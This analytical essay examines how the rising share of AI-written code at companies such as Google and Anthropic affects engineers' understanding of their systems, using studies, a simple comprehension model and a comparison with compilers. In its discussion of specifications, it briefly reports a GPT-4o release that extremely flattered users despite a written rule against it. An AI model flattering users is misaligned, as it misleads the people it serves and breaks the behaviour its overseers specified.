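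An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws before the merge. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool is clearly useful. But if it finds a bug and an agent fixes it, the product improves without anyone learning anything about the code. It would also have missed the other two-thirds of the bugs, which someone would still have had to diagnose.

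The Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks added, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The employee had presumably given the AI its instructions and seen the results, so the remark suggests that someone can supervise AI's work day after day without keeping track of it.

Some people at OpenAI also describe reading less code. *Comprehension Audits* quotes a researcher there, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, thought that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Neither was describing the whole company, but both work where AI writes most of the code, and neither treats close reading as normal.

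The surveys that report the most unread code come from companies that stand to gain from the findings. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a New Relic study in which most teams said they often ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line. Technology leaders rated that code higher in review than their own staff's code, yet the study found nearly twice as many critical problems in it once it was running. New Relic sells software for spotting problems in running programs, so it benefits from this finding. The same caution applies to *Why coding agents aren’t delivering the promised gains for engineering*, in which Law argues that understanding code has become the new bottleneck. Law runs the technology side of Undo, which sells debugging tools. He reports that 79% of engineering leaders see no faster releases, but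 releases can be slow for many other reasons.

### Code that works and code that someone understands

Google's latest figures seem to count against the worry about unread code. In the first four weeks after the company introduced Argon, its engineers submitted 30% more changes and rollbacks fell by a third, according to Pichai's remarks in Mint. A rollback reverses a change that has already been added to the codebase, usually because it caused problems.

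Pichai didn't say whether the number of rollbacks fell by a third or the rate did. Suppose engineers used to submit 1,000 changes in four weeks and reverse 30 of them, and now submit 1,300. If the number of rollbacks fell by a third, they now reverse 20, and the rate has dropped from 3% to about 1.5%. If the rate fell by a third, it is now 2%, or 26 rollbacks. In either case, Google's software seems to have broken less often per change in those four weeks.

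At He's company, too, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one declined slightly, while the share that engineers merged stayed roughly flat. Developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-authored pull request than in the week after another one, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than repairing AI's mistakes. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but note that these measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain.

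A low rollback rate is good evidence that code works but poor evidence that anyone understands it, because code can work even if nobody can explain it. Suppose an agent writes a payment system that waits 40 seconds before retrying a failed payment, because one bank blocks customers who retry sooner. The code runs for two years without a rollback. Then an engineer who doesn't know about the bank shortens the wait to speed up the checkout, and customers' payments start to fail. The team rolls back the engineer's change, so the agent's code still has no rollbacks against it. As with Naur's dead programs, the missing knowledge becomes apparent only when someone tries to change the code.

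An engineer who knows a system thoroughly can also type one zero too many into a setting and have to reverse the change within minutes. That adds a rollback that wasn't caused by a lack of understanding.

Rollbacks might even become rarer because people understand less. To roll back a change, a team has to work out which change caused the problem. If nobody understands the code, it may be easier to have an agent add a patch instead. There is no evidence that this is happening at Google, but if it were, the rollback figure would look better even as understanding declined.

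Over time, poor understanding should show up as slower changes and longer outages. AI may delay these effects by making the changes and diagnosing the outages itself. A company could be happy with software maintained this way, but it would be relying on the AI's ability to handle the code rather than on its engineers' knowledge of it.

### How review could still build understanding

Review can teach people about code they didn't write. In the blog posts and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, some developers said that reviewing AI's code had made them better at spotting subtle bugs. One treated it as the work of an overconfident junior colleague and read every line "like it's a puzzle". Agarwal and colleagues conclude that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on the team's expertise and how it organises the work. Their theory summarises what practitioners believe,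 so it still needs testing, but it fits the laboratory results, in which people who used the same tool differed widely in what they understood.

Reviewers can also question the AI about the code. Google's engineers told DORA that AI works as a tutor in unfamiliar languages and helps them navigate old code they know nothing about. In 2020, a reviewer might have spent a day working out a strange function written by someone who had left the company. An AI can now suggest an explanation in seconds. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two people who had AI write their code and then asked about it scored highest on the quiz.

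It is hard to tell whether the explanation is right. One engineer in Baolin and Harvey's material described using AI in an unfamiliar area as "the blind leading the blind". In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements of what should be true when the code runs. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Anyone who relies on such statements to understand a change may therefore become confident of something false.

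Better-written code should be easier to understand, and AI-written code seems to be improving. Many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and is now about as good, and the company counts how easily another engineer can follow the code as part of its quality. But clear code also gives a hurried reviewer less reason to stop and examine it. The practitioners in Agarwal's sources often warn that polished code makes reviewers less careful, and 51% of the developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said it was hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

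The most promising possibility is that AI checks the individual lines and people study the design. On Naur's account that would be a good arrangement, since a reviewer could build a theory of the program without checking every bracket. Some practitioners doubt that it works, because reviewers who look only at the result may never learn how the code produces it. "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish," one of them wrote. A design review would have to cover how the parts work together and why, as well as whether the feature does what the customer asked.

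No study described here tested what reviewers knew about the code after approving it. Judging by how Oertel's participants did on unseen code, a reviewer probably starts with a much weaker understanding than even an author who relied on a chat. Reviewers at work have an advantage over those participants because they often know the surrounding system, in many cases because they wrote parts of it. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that shallow reviews and less time spent coding will erode this knowledge, and with it the ability to review well. If they are right, review works better today than it will once the engineers who wrote the older code have left.

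## How much does a rising share tell us by itself?

Suppose that all anyone knows about a company is that its AI-authored share has gone from 25% to 75%, as Google's reported figure did. A small model shows how much comprehension that rise could cost. The model is only an illustration, and none of the studies discussed here proposes it. Let *s* be the AI-authored share, *h* how well people understand code that a person wrote, and *a* how well they understand code that an AI wrote for them. Their average comprehension of new code, *U*, is then

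U = (1 − s)h + s·a

or, rearranged,

U = h − s(h − a)

In the second version, the share matters only because it multiplies the gap between *h* and *a*. If people understood the AI's code as well as a person's, the gap would be zero, and the share could rise from 0 to 100% without reducing understanding. If the gap is large, every extra point of share reduces understanding. Companies publish *s* but not the gap, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that no frontier lab has published metrics of how well people understand what its agents produce. Redwood Research makes the same complaint about using the share to judge productivity, because nobody knows how to convert it into a speed-up for engineers.

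### Putting numbers into the model

Error-finding scores from Oertel and colleagues give rough values for *h* and *a*. People scored 88.5% on their own code, 80.0% on code they had produced with an AI chat and 66.9% on code they hadn't seen before. The 88.5% can serve as *h*. For *a*, 80.0% would suit an engineer who works closely with a chat, and 66.9% would suit one who accepts an agent's work without reading it. The unseen code is a fair stand-in for unread AI code because an AI had written it for two of the three tasks.

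| How well people understand the AI's code | Average at a 25% share | Average at a 75% share | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like code from a chat throughout (80.0) | 86.4 | 82.1 | 4.3 |
| Like unseen code throughout (66.9) | 83.1 | 72.3 | 10.8 |
| Improves from 66.9 to 80.0 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 1.0 |
| Worsens from 80.0 to 66.9 | 86.4 | 72.3 | 14.1 |

The same tripling of the share lowers understanding by anywhere from 1 to 14 points. In the third row, engineers get better at following the AI's code while the AI takes over most of the writing, and the two changes almost cancel out. They would cancel exactly if the gap shrank to a third of its size while the share tripled.

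It is hard to say which row is closest to what happened at Google. The move from completions to agents suggests the last row, because engineers have less contact with an agent's code. Better models and the habit of asking them for explanations would make that row less likely.

Comprehension can also fall while the share stays the same. At a constant 75%, a drop in *a* from 80.0 to 66.9 lowers the average by 9.8 points, more than twice as much as tripling the share does in the first row.

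Participants found two-thirds of the errors even in programs they had never seen, so having written the code added only 21.6 points to their scores. Engineers at a 75% share keep about 70% of that advantage in the first row and 25% in the second. A 75% share would mean that engineers had lost three-quarters of their familiarity with the code only if they learned nothing about the AI's code by prompting for it, reviewing it or working with it.

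These values come from 35 people and very small programs. The 80.0 also covers programs that a person wrote with an AI chat, so the score for purely AI-written lines may be lower. The choice of test matters even more. Balepur and colleagues found a gap of 23 points on questions about what the code was for, but only one point on questions about the effect of a change. A rise in the AI-written share from 25% to 75% would therefore lower the score by 11.5 points on the first test and half a point on the second.

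The model also leaves out that *h* and *a* probably depend on the share. Oertel and colleagues found that people took longer to find errors in programs with a higher proportion of AI lines, so *a* may fall as *s* rises. An engineer who writes only a few lines a week may understand even those less well, because she no longer knows the code around them. Either effect would make comprehension fall faster than the model predicts.

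### More code to understand

The share of code written by AI doesn't show how much code there is. Anthropic reports that merged code per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024. If Claude writes 80% of it, an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 now merges 800, of which 640 are Claude's. The other 160 are still 1.6 times what she merged in 2024. On these figures, Claude's share rose sharply without any fall in the amount of other code, while the amount of code to understand grew eightfold.

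The same calculation probably comes out differently at Google, where engineers may well be writing much less code than they used to. When the AI-written share goes from 25% to 75%, the rest shrinks from three-quarters of the total to one-quarter, so total output would have to triple for the amount of other code to stay the same. Google has reported no such increase. The 30% rise in submitted changes after Argon's launch is relative to the period just before it, not to 2024.

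The 1.6 is a rough figure. The eightfold increase is for the typical engineer, while the 80% is for all merged code. If a few heavy users of agents account for much of Claude's output, Claude's share of the typical engineer's code is below 80%. Auto-generated files and gaps in attribution also inflate the remaining 20%. Anthropic also gives two different baselines, 2024 in one passage and 2021 to 2025 in another.

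Newer figures show that the share of code not written by AI is a poor measure of how much code people write themselves. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Average daily volume per engineer over the preceding three months was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. At exactly 90% and 45 times, an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 now contributes 4,500, and 450 of them aren't Claude's. Taken literally, her non-Claude code has nearly tripled since the previous quarter, yet engineers spend less of their time writing code line by line, according to the same filing.

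She surely didn't type all 450 lines. Most of them may be machine output that the attribution misses, or the filing may use a different counting method from the earlier article. A few people running large numbers of agents could also raise the average far above the typical engineer's output. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a "contribution", and that Anthropic acknowledges no third party has verified several of its internal metrics.

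The amount of code can matter more than the share written by AI. Suppose faults are equally common in all code, and the engineer who had 100 lines a day in 2024 had 100 faults to find over some period. At the rate for self-written code, she would miss about 12 of them. With eight times the code and an 80% AI share, she has 800 faults to find. Even if she understands Claude's code as well as Oertel and colleagues' participants understood code from a chat, she misses about 146. Her average score has fallen only from 88.5 to 81.7, but she misses nearly 13 times as many faults, mostly because there is eight times as much code. She also finds more than seven times as many faults as before, so she understands more code in total even though her cognitive debt has grown.

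That calculation is generous because it assumes that she studies 800 lines as carefully as she used to study 100, and evidence from public AI projects suggests otherwise. *Comprehension Audits* found that the code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to between 36% and 46% of the earlier level, which works out to roughly 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. This estimate is crude because the comment rate covers only reviewed code, but it resembles the pattern at He's company. Only about 17% of pull requests in these projects had detectable signs of AI, so anyone looking only at that share would have missed most of the change. The paper cautions that a change in such measures doesn't prove bad comprehension and that stable measures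 aren't evidence of good comprehension.

Eight times as many lines of code may not be eight times as much to understand, because Claude may write less concisely than a person. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much agents speed up Anthropic's researchers, assuming that lines of code are as good and as concise as they were before 2025. All his models gave a factor of more than two, though he notes that some colleagues disagree with his conclusion. If Claude instead needs 1.5 times as many lines as a person to do the same thing, the engineer's 640 Claude lines do the work of about 430. What she has to understand has then grown sixfold, though somebody would still have to read all 640 lines.

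### New code and the code already there

The published shares mostly describe new code, but engineers have to understand a whole system, much of which may be years old. Suppose a codebase of a million lines, all written by people, grows by 10% in a year, and AI writes 75% of the additions. At the end of the year, AI has written 75,000 of the 1.1 million lines, or about 7%. If nobody understands those lines better than code they have never seen, average comprehension of the whole system is about 1.5 points lower than if people had written them.

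If the people who wrote a tenth of the old code left and nobody else had learned it, understanding would fall by about two points on the same measure, but AI's share of the code would not change.

With steady growth of *g* a year and nothing deleted, the AI-written part of the codebase after *n* years is

s × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + g)ⁿ)

If a codebase grows 10% a year and AI writes 75% of the new code, AI-written code makes up 28% of the codebase after five years and passes half in the twelfth year. The 10% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the codebase doubles in a year, the AI-written part is 37.5% at the end of that year. Anthropic's codebase seems to be growing much faster than that. The company's headcount went from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to Infobae. If its engineering staff grew in proportion, 45 times as much code per engineer would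 mean about 250 times as much code per day. At that rate, three months would add as much code as about sixty years at the 2024 pace.

Many newer projects used AI from the start. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conversation to Contribution*, collected developers' chats with AI coding assistants from 1,240 public repositories. In 632 of them, the first recorded chat took place by the time the repository was created on GitHub. The sample contains only projects that saved such chats, so it can't show how common this is. But a project that used AI from the start may have hardly any older code for people to know well, and AI's share of the new code is close to its share of all the code.

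The best evidence is that AI-written code lasts. If it didn't, AI's share of the codebase would grow more slowly. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines that people and agents had added to 215 public repositories. When each pull request counted equally, an agent's line was 17% less likely than a person's to be modified at any given moment. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) then used 88 analyses to test how much such results depend on the method. In almost all of them, code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across repositories found that its code was modified sooner than human code. After the researchers accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together, only 3 did, which is no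 more than chance would produce.

Rahman and colleagues also found, by every count they used, that people made most of the later modifications to agents' code. Making these modifications gives people some chance to learn code they barely looked at when it arrived. But the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a person can commit a modification that an AI wrote.

New lines also replace old ones. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), commits that delete thousands of lines are 36% more frequent among AI-assisted commits than among human ones. If an agent rewrites a module that a team has known for years, the codebase stays the same size, but the team has lost code it understood. Deleting a module that nobody understood leaves the team with less code it doesn't understand.

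### Routine code and core logic

The model gives every line equal weight, although some lines matter far more than others. Suppose a company's agent changes 50,000 lines to replace an old function with a new one, and engineers write another 50,000 lines by hand that month. The AI-authored share is 50%, but anyone who knows the replacement rule understands nearly everything about the agent's half. If the share was 20% the month before, it has risen by 30 points with almost no loss of understanding.

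People also seem to choose which tasks they give to AI. Eleven of the participants interviewed by Oertel and colleagues said they were more comfortable giving AI tasks that were less critical, less complex or easy to check. Seven avoided AI for hobby projects or when learning something new, because they wanted to keep control or understand the work properly. If whole companies behave the same way, early increases in the share reduce understanding much less than later ones.

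For example, a product might have 900 lines of routine code and 100 lines of core logic, and the two parts might be equally important to understand. An agent first takes over 800 of the routine lines, which people then understand no better than code they have never seen. AI's share of the code goes from zero to 80%, and comprehension, weighted by importance, falls from 88.5 to 78.9. When the agent then takes over the core logic, the share rises by 10 points, to 90%, but comprehension falls by another 10.8 points, more than it fell in the first step.

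Some AI-written code doesn't replace code that people would have written. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic cites it as an example of work that people otherwise wouldn't have done. The fixes therefore raised the AI-written share without taking away an engineer's chance to learn the code by fixing it, although someone may later have to understand them.

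The share can rise even when nobody changes how they use AI. Suppose a company has two teams. Team A produces 100 lines of code a day, 90% of them written by AI, and team B produces 300, 10% of them written by AI. The company's share is 30%. If team A grows until it produces 900 lines a day and each team's share stays the same, the company's share rises to 70%. Something similar could happen in public code, where Fang and colleagues found heavier AI use in smaller, less mature and less collaborative projects. Many new one-person projects would raise the overall share, but a one-person project has no team whose shared understanding could decline.

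The model's average is also the same whether AI writes 75% of the code in each of four equal teams or all of the code in three teams and none in the fourth. But in the second case, three teams may have nobody who has written any of their recent code.

### Near 100%

Once AI writes 95% of a company's code, that share can rise by only five more percentage points, which in the model lowers comprehension by at most 1.1 points. With the share still at 95%, a change in how people work with the AI could lower comprehension by more than 12 points, if they went from understanding its code as well as code from a chat to understanding it only as well as code they haven't seen.

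One employee quoted by Anthropic had written no code for about five months. If that person still directs an agent, the AI share of their code has been 100% throughout and can't rise, whether they study everything the agent produces or have stopped looking at it. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a codebase written entirely by AI. The AI share was useless for following its development, but the commits still differed in what had prompted them. Two AI models classified between 10.4% and 13.6% of them as reactive, compared with a median of 20% across 7,557 GitHub projects. The proportion of reactive commits measures maintenance rather than comprehension, but it can still change from month to month.

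Other figures from Anthropic have changed as the share neared 100%. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from effectively nothing at the start of 2026. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. *Comprehension Audits* points out that the person doesn't have to understand the work to do this. Anthropic also reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. They may intervene less because Claude makes fewer mistakes, or because they follow its work less closely. Either way, people's contact with the code has been changing in ways that the share's rise from 80% to 90% hardly reflects.

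### When a change in the share is informative

A change in the share is most informative when little else is changing. For example, a team might maintain one product, keep the same agent and review habits for six months, and produce about as much code as before. If its AI share, measured the same way throughout, rises from 30% to 60%, and the AI hasn't just been given the routine work, average comprehension has probably fallen, because all four laboratory experiments point to weaker understanding of code people produce with AI than of code they mostly write themselves. The size of the fall is uncertain. Using the scores from Oertel and colleagues, it would be 2.6 points if the team understands the AI's code as well as code from a chat, and 6.5 points if it understands that code only as well as code it hasn't seen.

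The companies' figures since 2024 are far from meeting these conditions. At Google, the tools changed between the 25% figure and the 75% figure, and the definition may have changed too. At Anthropic, output per engineer has grown so much that the volume of code is probably a bigger problem than the share, which is now too close to 100% to be much use as a warning.

Comparing two companies at a single moment is even riskier. If AI writes 60% of one company's code and its engineers understand that code as well as they would code from a chat, their average comprehension in the model is 83.4. If AI writes only 30% of another company's code but its engineers don't read it, their average is 82.0, slightly lower despite the smaller share.

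## Did earlier machine-written code mean lost understanding?

For decades, compilers have written nearly all of the machine code that computers run. Almost nobody reads that code, and few people call this a loss of understanding. If a company had published the machine-written share of its machine code in 1985, the figure would have been close to 100%. Anyone who considers a high AI-written share bad news has to explain why the 1985 figure would not have been bad news too.

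Programmers often compare AI-written code with earlier machine-written code. *I still care about the code* (2025), an essay in a series by technologists at the consultancy Thoughtworks, recounts people predicting that programmers will stop working directly with code, as most did with assembly language, the human-readable form of machine code. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), a writer at the security firm Trail of Bits reports hearing a similar argument from people building with AI. They said that the old guard resisted the language C forty years ago because it gave them less control than assembly, and that the same is happening now with AI.

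When a programmer writes `total = price * quantity`, a compiler turns the line into instructions for a particular processor to fetch two numbers from memory, multiply them and store the result. The compiler may rearrange instructions to make the program faster, but the rules of the language determine what the line means. If the program doesn't work as expected, the programmer has probably misunderstood the language, because compilers are rarely wrong. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* gives this as the reason programmers can find faults by studying the source without reading the machine code.

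Some knowledge did disappear. Adam Shostack, writing on the Shostack + Friends Blog, thinks hardly anyone can still reason about machine code except people who build compilers or chips, or exploit security flaws. Other programmers lose little, because they can read the source code to see what their programs do.

### The doubts of the 1950s

Before 1954, programmers wrote almost everything in machine code or assembly language. They called any software that took over part of this work "automatic programming", even if it only fetched ready-made routines from a library. Programmers were sceptical of these systems, according to *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) by John Backus, who led the IBM team behind the language FORTRAN. The early systems slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten, which helped convince programmers that nobody could automate the writing of efficient code.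 Scepticism grew when systems that enthusiasts had publicly credited with "almost human abilities to understand the language and needs of the user" turned out to be clumsy.

Backus's team therefore concentrated on speed. The team told IBM's customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months, but finished it more than two years later, in April 1957. The compiler produced code so efficient that it startled programmers who studied it. Team members were often "astonished" by how the compiler had rearranged a program, but the colleagues who had worked on the relevant part could explain what it had done.

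In an earlier memoir, *Programming in America in the 1950s* (1976), Backus writes of a "priesthood" of programmers who scorned plans to open their craft to more people. He admits his impressions are biased, and he was among those they scorned. But the doubts he describes were about efficiency and who should be able to program, not comprehension. He says the machine-level programs of the time were already "unreadable", so nobody could adapt them to new uses. FORTRAN let people read formulas instead, which probably made programs easier to understand. The sceptics' mistake about speed is therefore weak evidence that today's worry about understanding is also mistaken.

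### Where an AI differs from a compiler

A compiler needs a complete program, while an AI will accept an instruction such as "let customers cancel their orders". That leaves open whether customers can cancel after the goods have shipped, and who pays for the return. The AI has to settle these questions, and if the engineer doesn't notice, the company has a returns policy that no person chose. A practitioner in a Thoughtworks discussion had an AI decide for itself whether to add a database.

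Compilers also make choices. In FORTRAN, the same statement could produce no instructions in one place and many in another. But a correct compiler's choices don't change the results the programmer asked for, whereas an AI's can. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) says that developers often don't realise an agent is making important design decisions without them. Konrad and colleagues, cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), argue that nobody reviews the decisions agents now make about a system's architecture. Those decisions may still be good, even if nobody on the team could explain the resulting design. Larsen and Moghaddam, cited in the same paper, found no change in the number of architectural "smells", or signs of poor structure, after Java projects adopted agents.

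The most common objection to the analogy is that compilers are predictable and AI isn't. Ouyang and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote different programs when they repeated the same request, and according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), this happened even with settings meant to remove randomness. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on data analysis and found that two AI agents could reach different conclusions from the same data. Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, points out that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get the same bugs every time, but he can't store his prompts and expect the same behaviour (quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*).

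Haldar replies in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that the analogy was only ever about a step up in abstraction, and that all engineering combines unreliable parts. That seems fair if something catches the parts that fail. Predictability may matter less for understanding than either side supposes. Even if an AI always wrote the same code for "let customers cancel their orders", the engineer wouldn't know how it handled returns until she read the code.

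Programmers also keep the source they give to a compiler, but they often throw away what they tell an AI. In his 2025 conference talk *The New Code*, Sean Grove of OpenAI said it is as if they "shred the source" and carefully keep the compiled program. He compared reading code to trying to recover a programmer's intentions from machine code. Even good code, he said, doesn't usually contain all of a team's goals, so readers have to infer them.

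### Could understanding move up a level?

Grove's solution is to write and keep a specification, a document that sets out what the software should do and why. People would debate and revise the specification, and AI would produce the code from it. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues for the same approach in *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall* (2026), where he advises, "Write down what you mean." Both work for companies that sell AI coding tools, but their argument fits Naur's view that programmers' knowledge comes from matching a program to the world rather than from typing. If they are right, a team could know its product well even if AI wrote all the code.

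Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, present a system for which the compiler analogy largely holds. A person writes only a formal specification. An AI supplies the program, along with mathematical proofs that conventional software checks. One proof has to establish that the program satisfies the specification, and another that the specification allows only one output for each input:

if q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂), then o₁ = o₂

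Here q(*x*, *o*) means that *o* is an acceptable output for the permitted input *x*. To ask for the largest number in a list, the programmer states that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is greater. For the list 3, 8, 5, only 8 qualifies. If she left out the first condition, 9 and 10 would qualify too. The proof would then fail, so the AI could not choose one of them unnoticed.

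The Harvard team gave three specifications to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and both AIs completed every proof, but their programs were very different. After a round of optimisation, Claude's Sudoku solver finished a set of hard puzzles in 0.13 seconds, while Astra's took almost 48 seconds. Both solvers must still give the same answers, and a person can know what those answers will be without reading either program. People can therefore understand what a program does without being able to predict its code, as long as the specification is complete and something reliable checks the result. However, the specification doesn't control speed, and an error in the checking software could cause it to accept an incorrect program.

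Completeness has a price, which the sizes of the specifications and of the first working programs make clear.

| Program | Lines of specification | Lines of code by Claude | Lines of code by Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 303 | 76 |
| Data compression | 81 | 448 | 72 |
| Interpreter for a small language | 166 | 257 | 187 |
| Djinnlang's own translator | 4,088 | – | 4,715 |

Astra's compression program is shorter than its specification. The translator's specification is more than half as long as its code, though Henniger and colleagues deliberately repeated themselves in it so that the checker could find contradictions. Claude took about six hours and 236 dollars to turn the 81 lines on compression into a working program.

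Those line counts fit what Gabriella Gonzalez, who writes the blog Haskell for all, argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026). She says that a specification precise enough to reliably produce a working program has to turn into code or something very like it. Her example is Symphony, a tool that OpenAI published with a specification for others to build from. The specification was a sixth as long as OpenAI's code for the tool, and some of it was code. When she had Claude Code build Symphony from it in the language Haskell, the result had several bugs. After she had those fixed, the program still made no progress on a request to create an empty repository.

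That was one attempt in an uncommon language, and newer AI systems might succeed. But her point about precision doesn't depend on the AI's ability. She notes that most human-written software for YAML, a widely used data format, doesn't fully follow the format's specification, even though it is extremely detailed and comes with tests.

Hillel Wayne, quoted in Prinz Software's *The Spec-Code Gap*, describes a specification as an abstraction that a set of possible programs can satisfy. On this view, a specification can be much shorter than the code because it leaves out details nobody cares about. This answers part of Gonzalez's objection, but somebody has to know which details matter, such as the rule for goods that have already shipped, and which may not, such as the colour of a cancel button.

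People often discover such design questions only while building the software. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) objects to writing the whole specification in advance because a large system involves many small design decisions that nobody can foresee. Some supporters of specifications agree, including Breunig (2026), whose *Learnings from a No-Code Library* describes a feedback loop in which people have to keep the specification, tests and code consistent with one another. Aporia, an experimental tool, prompts the programmer with design questions as they come up and stores the answers in an editable "Decision Bank", with tests for each. In a study of 14 programmers, the tool kept programmer and agent in agreement during the design, though the sample is too small to suggest how it would work on a system that many people maintain for years.

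A specification also describes what software should do, which may not be what it does. Grove's main example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its AI models to behave. It already included a warning against flattering users when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was extremely flattering. The document helped people recognise the behaviour as a fault, but anyone who had relied on it to predict the model's behaviour would have been wrong. Tests narrow the gap between a specification and what the software does, and the Thoughtworks essayist wants to keep up with at least the test code. But tests can't close the gap, because they only check the cases that someone thought of.

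Understanding won't move up from the code to the specification if AI writes the specification too and nobody studies it. Gonzalez thinks Symphony's specification reads like unedited AI output. Henniger and colleagues had an AI write the specifications for their three test programs, but they checked its work carefully.

### Generators, libraries and copied code

Code generators write source code from a short description, such as a list of the fields in a customer record. They are much like compilers, because people keep the description and can rerun the generator whenever it changes. At Google, automated systems were already making more changes than people around 2015. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* reports that on a typical workday engineers committed 16,000 changes to the shared codebase and automated systems committed 24,000, or 60% of the total. Some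 of the automated changes were probably to data or settings. Even so, engineers could know the system while machines made most of the changes to it, presumably because they knew the rules behind most of those changes.

Libraries are a different case, because people wrote them but most of their users never read the code. A programmer who sorts a list with a library function needs to know what the function promises, but can leave how it works to the people who maintain it. A popular library also has thousands of users who report its faults. In *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, Eline (2026) similarly regards compilers as the product of a software community and not just pieces of code. A function that an agent has just written for one company has no such community, so if the engineer who asked for it didn't study it, nobody may have.

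Copied snippets are the closest precedent for AI-written code. Long before chatbots, programmers pasted code from websites without always working out how it worked, so they already lacked some of the understanding that people now fear losing. But a snippet is usually short, and the programmer has to find it and fit it into the program, whereas an AI agent can add thousands of lines that already fit.

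### Code that colleagues wrote

On a large system, most engineers work mainly with code that someone else wrote. Google had two billion lines of code and 25,000 developers, or about 80,000 lines per developer. Together, the developers changed about 15 million lines a week, or 600 each. Even an engineer who typed all her own code would have written only a tiny part of the system. She could still make sense of much of the rest, like the participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, who found two-thirds of the errors in code they had never seen.

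Google didn't need every engineer to know all of its code, because each directory had owners, usually the developers working on that project, who decided whether to accept a change. An engineer working in unfamiliar code could rely on someone who knew it well. That arrangement stops working if AI wrote the code and its owners can't answer questions about it.

A human author can usually say why the code is the way it is, but people forget, invent reasons afterwards and change jobs. An AI may already be a better source than a busy colleague for questions about what the code does, although engineers still have to check its answers.

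Questions about why code was written a certain way are harder to answer, because the code often doesn't include the reason. In the earlier example, an AI could quickly find that the payment system waits 40 seconds before trying again, and it might plausibly suggest that the delay prevents overload. But it could name the bank that blocks faster retries only if the bank's rules were public or someone had written that down where the AI could find it. *Spec-Driven Development*, a guide by the consultancy Software Mansion, compares an agent in this position to a new developer who has to rediscover the context of a poorly documented project.

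The agent that wrote the code is in much the same position once its session ends, unless the team kept the conversation. With a good record, an AI could retrieve the engineer's original request and the alternatives they considered. But records can be wrong or out of date. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* reports that an architecture document helped an AI write code that followed the intended design, but cautions that such guidance helps only if it is correct. Someone who knows the system has to notice when the guidance is wrong.

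## What would have to be reported beside the share?

A company can't tell from its AI-authored share whether it still has people who know its systems well enough to spot an outdated record. It could learn much of this from data it mostly has already, such as how much code it merges and how much of that code belongs to systems that must not fail. To learn the rest, it would have to test its engineers. Two invented companies, each with 500 engineers and the same AI-authored share, show how much the extra figures matter.

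| Figure for one quarter | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-authored share of merged lines | 75% | 75% |
| Lines merged | 1 million | 4 million |
| Lines that nobody read | 50,000 | 1.6 million |
| Unread lines in critical systems | 1,000 | 80,000 |

Company B has probably lost far more understanding, though A's engineers may take in little of the code they read, and most of B's unread code may come from one mechanical replacement that everyone there understands.

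### Method and volume

Publishing the unit, the scope and the attribution method would take almost no extra work, because a company has to settle all of them before it can calculate a share. Readers would then know whether 75% refers to characters that engineers accepted while typing or to whole changes by agents. A company could still switch to a more flattering method, but it could avoid misleading readers by publishing both the old and the new figure for the quarter in which it switches. An outside auditor could also recalculate the share for a random sample of changes, but would need access to private code and to the AI tool's records.

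Total volume is just as easy to report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Code produces 2.6 million public commits a week on GitHub, or 4.5% of the total. Those two numbers imply a total of about 58 million. If only the percentage were reported, readers couldn't tell whether a later rise to 9% meant that Claude Code's output had doubled or that everyone else's had halved.

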